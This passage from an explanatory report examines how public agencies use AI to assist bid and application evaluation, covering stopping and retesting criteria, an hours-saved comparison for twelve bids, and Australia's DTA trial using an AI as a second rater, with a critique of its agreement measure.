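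The agency should decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool. Roe and Turnipseed suggest pausing AI-assisted evaluation if, for example, the tool's confidence score falls below a tested level. In the Georgia pilot, the LLM rated its own confidence from 1 to 5, but the Authority acknowledges that these ratings are "not statistical". Errors found in an audit would be a better trigger. Stopping is also much less disruptive if the evaluators have already read and rated the bids, since they can continue without the tool.

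Roe and Turnipseed also want agencies to retest every tool on a fixed schedule and suspend any that misses its retest. An agency should retest after a major update as well, because the earlier results may not apply to the new version.

### Whether the checking is worth the time

Suppose a manual compliance check takes three minutes per requirement and each flag takes five minutes to investigate. The search for omissions returns 15 passages per bid, and someone reads each one in two minutes.

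| Work on the twelve bids | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking 600 requirements by hand | 30 hours | |
| Investigating 42 flags | | 3.5 hours |
| Checking the five most important requirements in every bid | | 3 hours |
| Auditing 80 passes | | 4 hours |
| Reading passages from the search for omissions | | 6 hours |
| Total | 30 hours | 16.5 hours |

The agency saves 13.5 hours. If three evaluators each spend four hours reading each bid, reading takes another 144 hours with or without the AI, so the saving is under 8% of the total. If testing the tool takes 40 hours, the agency needs three similar tenders to recover that time. The better reason to use AI here is that it might find page 143 when all three evaluators have missed it.

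The savings can be much larger when there are thousands of similar applications. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency receives around 20,000 applications for a panel of IT suppliers, according to iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews*. Two employees independently rate each supplier's case study from 1 to 5, and the agency accepts the result if the ratings are within one point of each other. The agency tested an AI as one of the two raters on 268 past applications.

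| | Two people | A person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed within the permitted margin | 81% | 84% |
| Average difference in rating | 0.92 | 0.76 |

*DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025) describes a plan in which a person and an AI each score a case study. If the scores differ significantly or the case study is rated unacceptable, the agency sets the AI's score aside and a second person reviews the application. The AI can't reject an application or judge value for money. If the 84% agreement rate held, the agency would need about 1.16 human ratings per case study instead of 2, before counting the extra reviews of unacceptable ones. For 20,000 case studies, that would save up to 16,800 ratings.

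This is the most specific official procedure among these examples, but agreement within one point is an easy test to pass. An AI that gave every case study a 3 would agree with any person who gave a 2, 3 or 4. The agency also measured correlation, which would expose such an AI, but iTnews doesn't report the result. With only 268 applications, the difference between 81% and 84% could also be due to chance. The agency planned a larger test on 6,448, which would measure agreement much more precisely. The agency should also report results separately for case studies that people rated 1 or 2, to show whether the AI can recognise poor ones.
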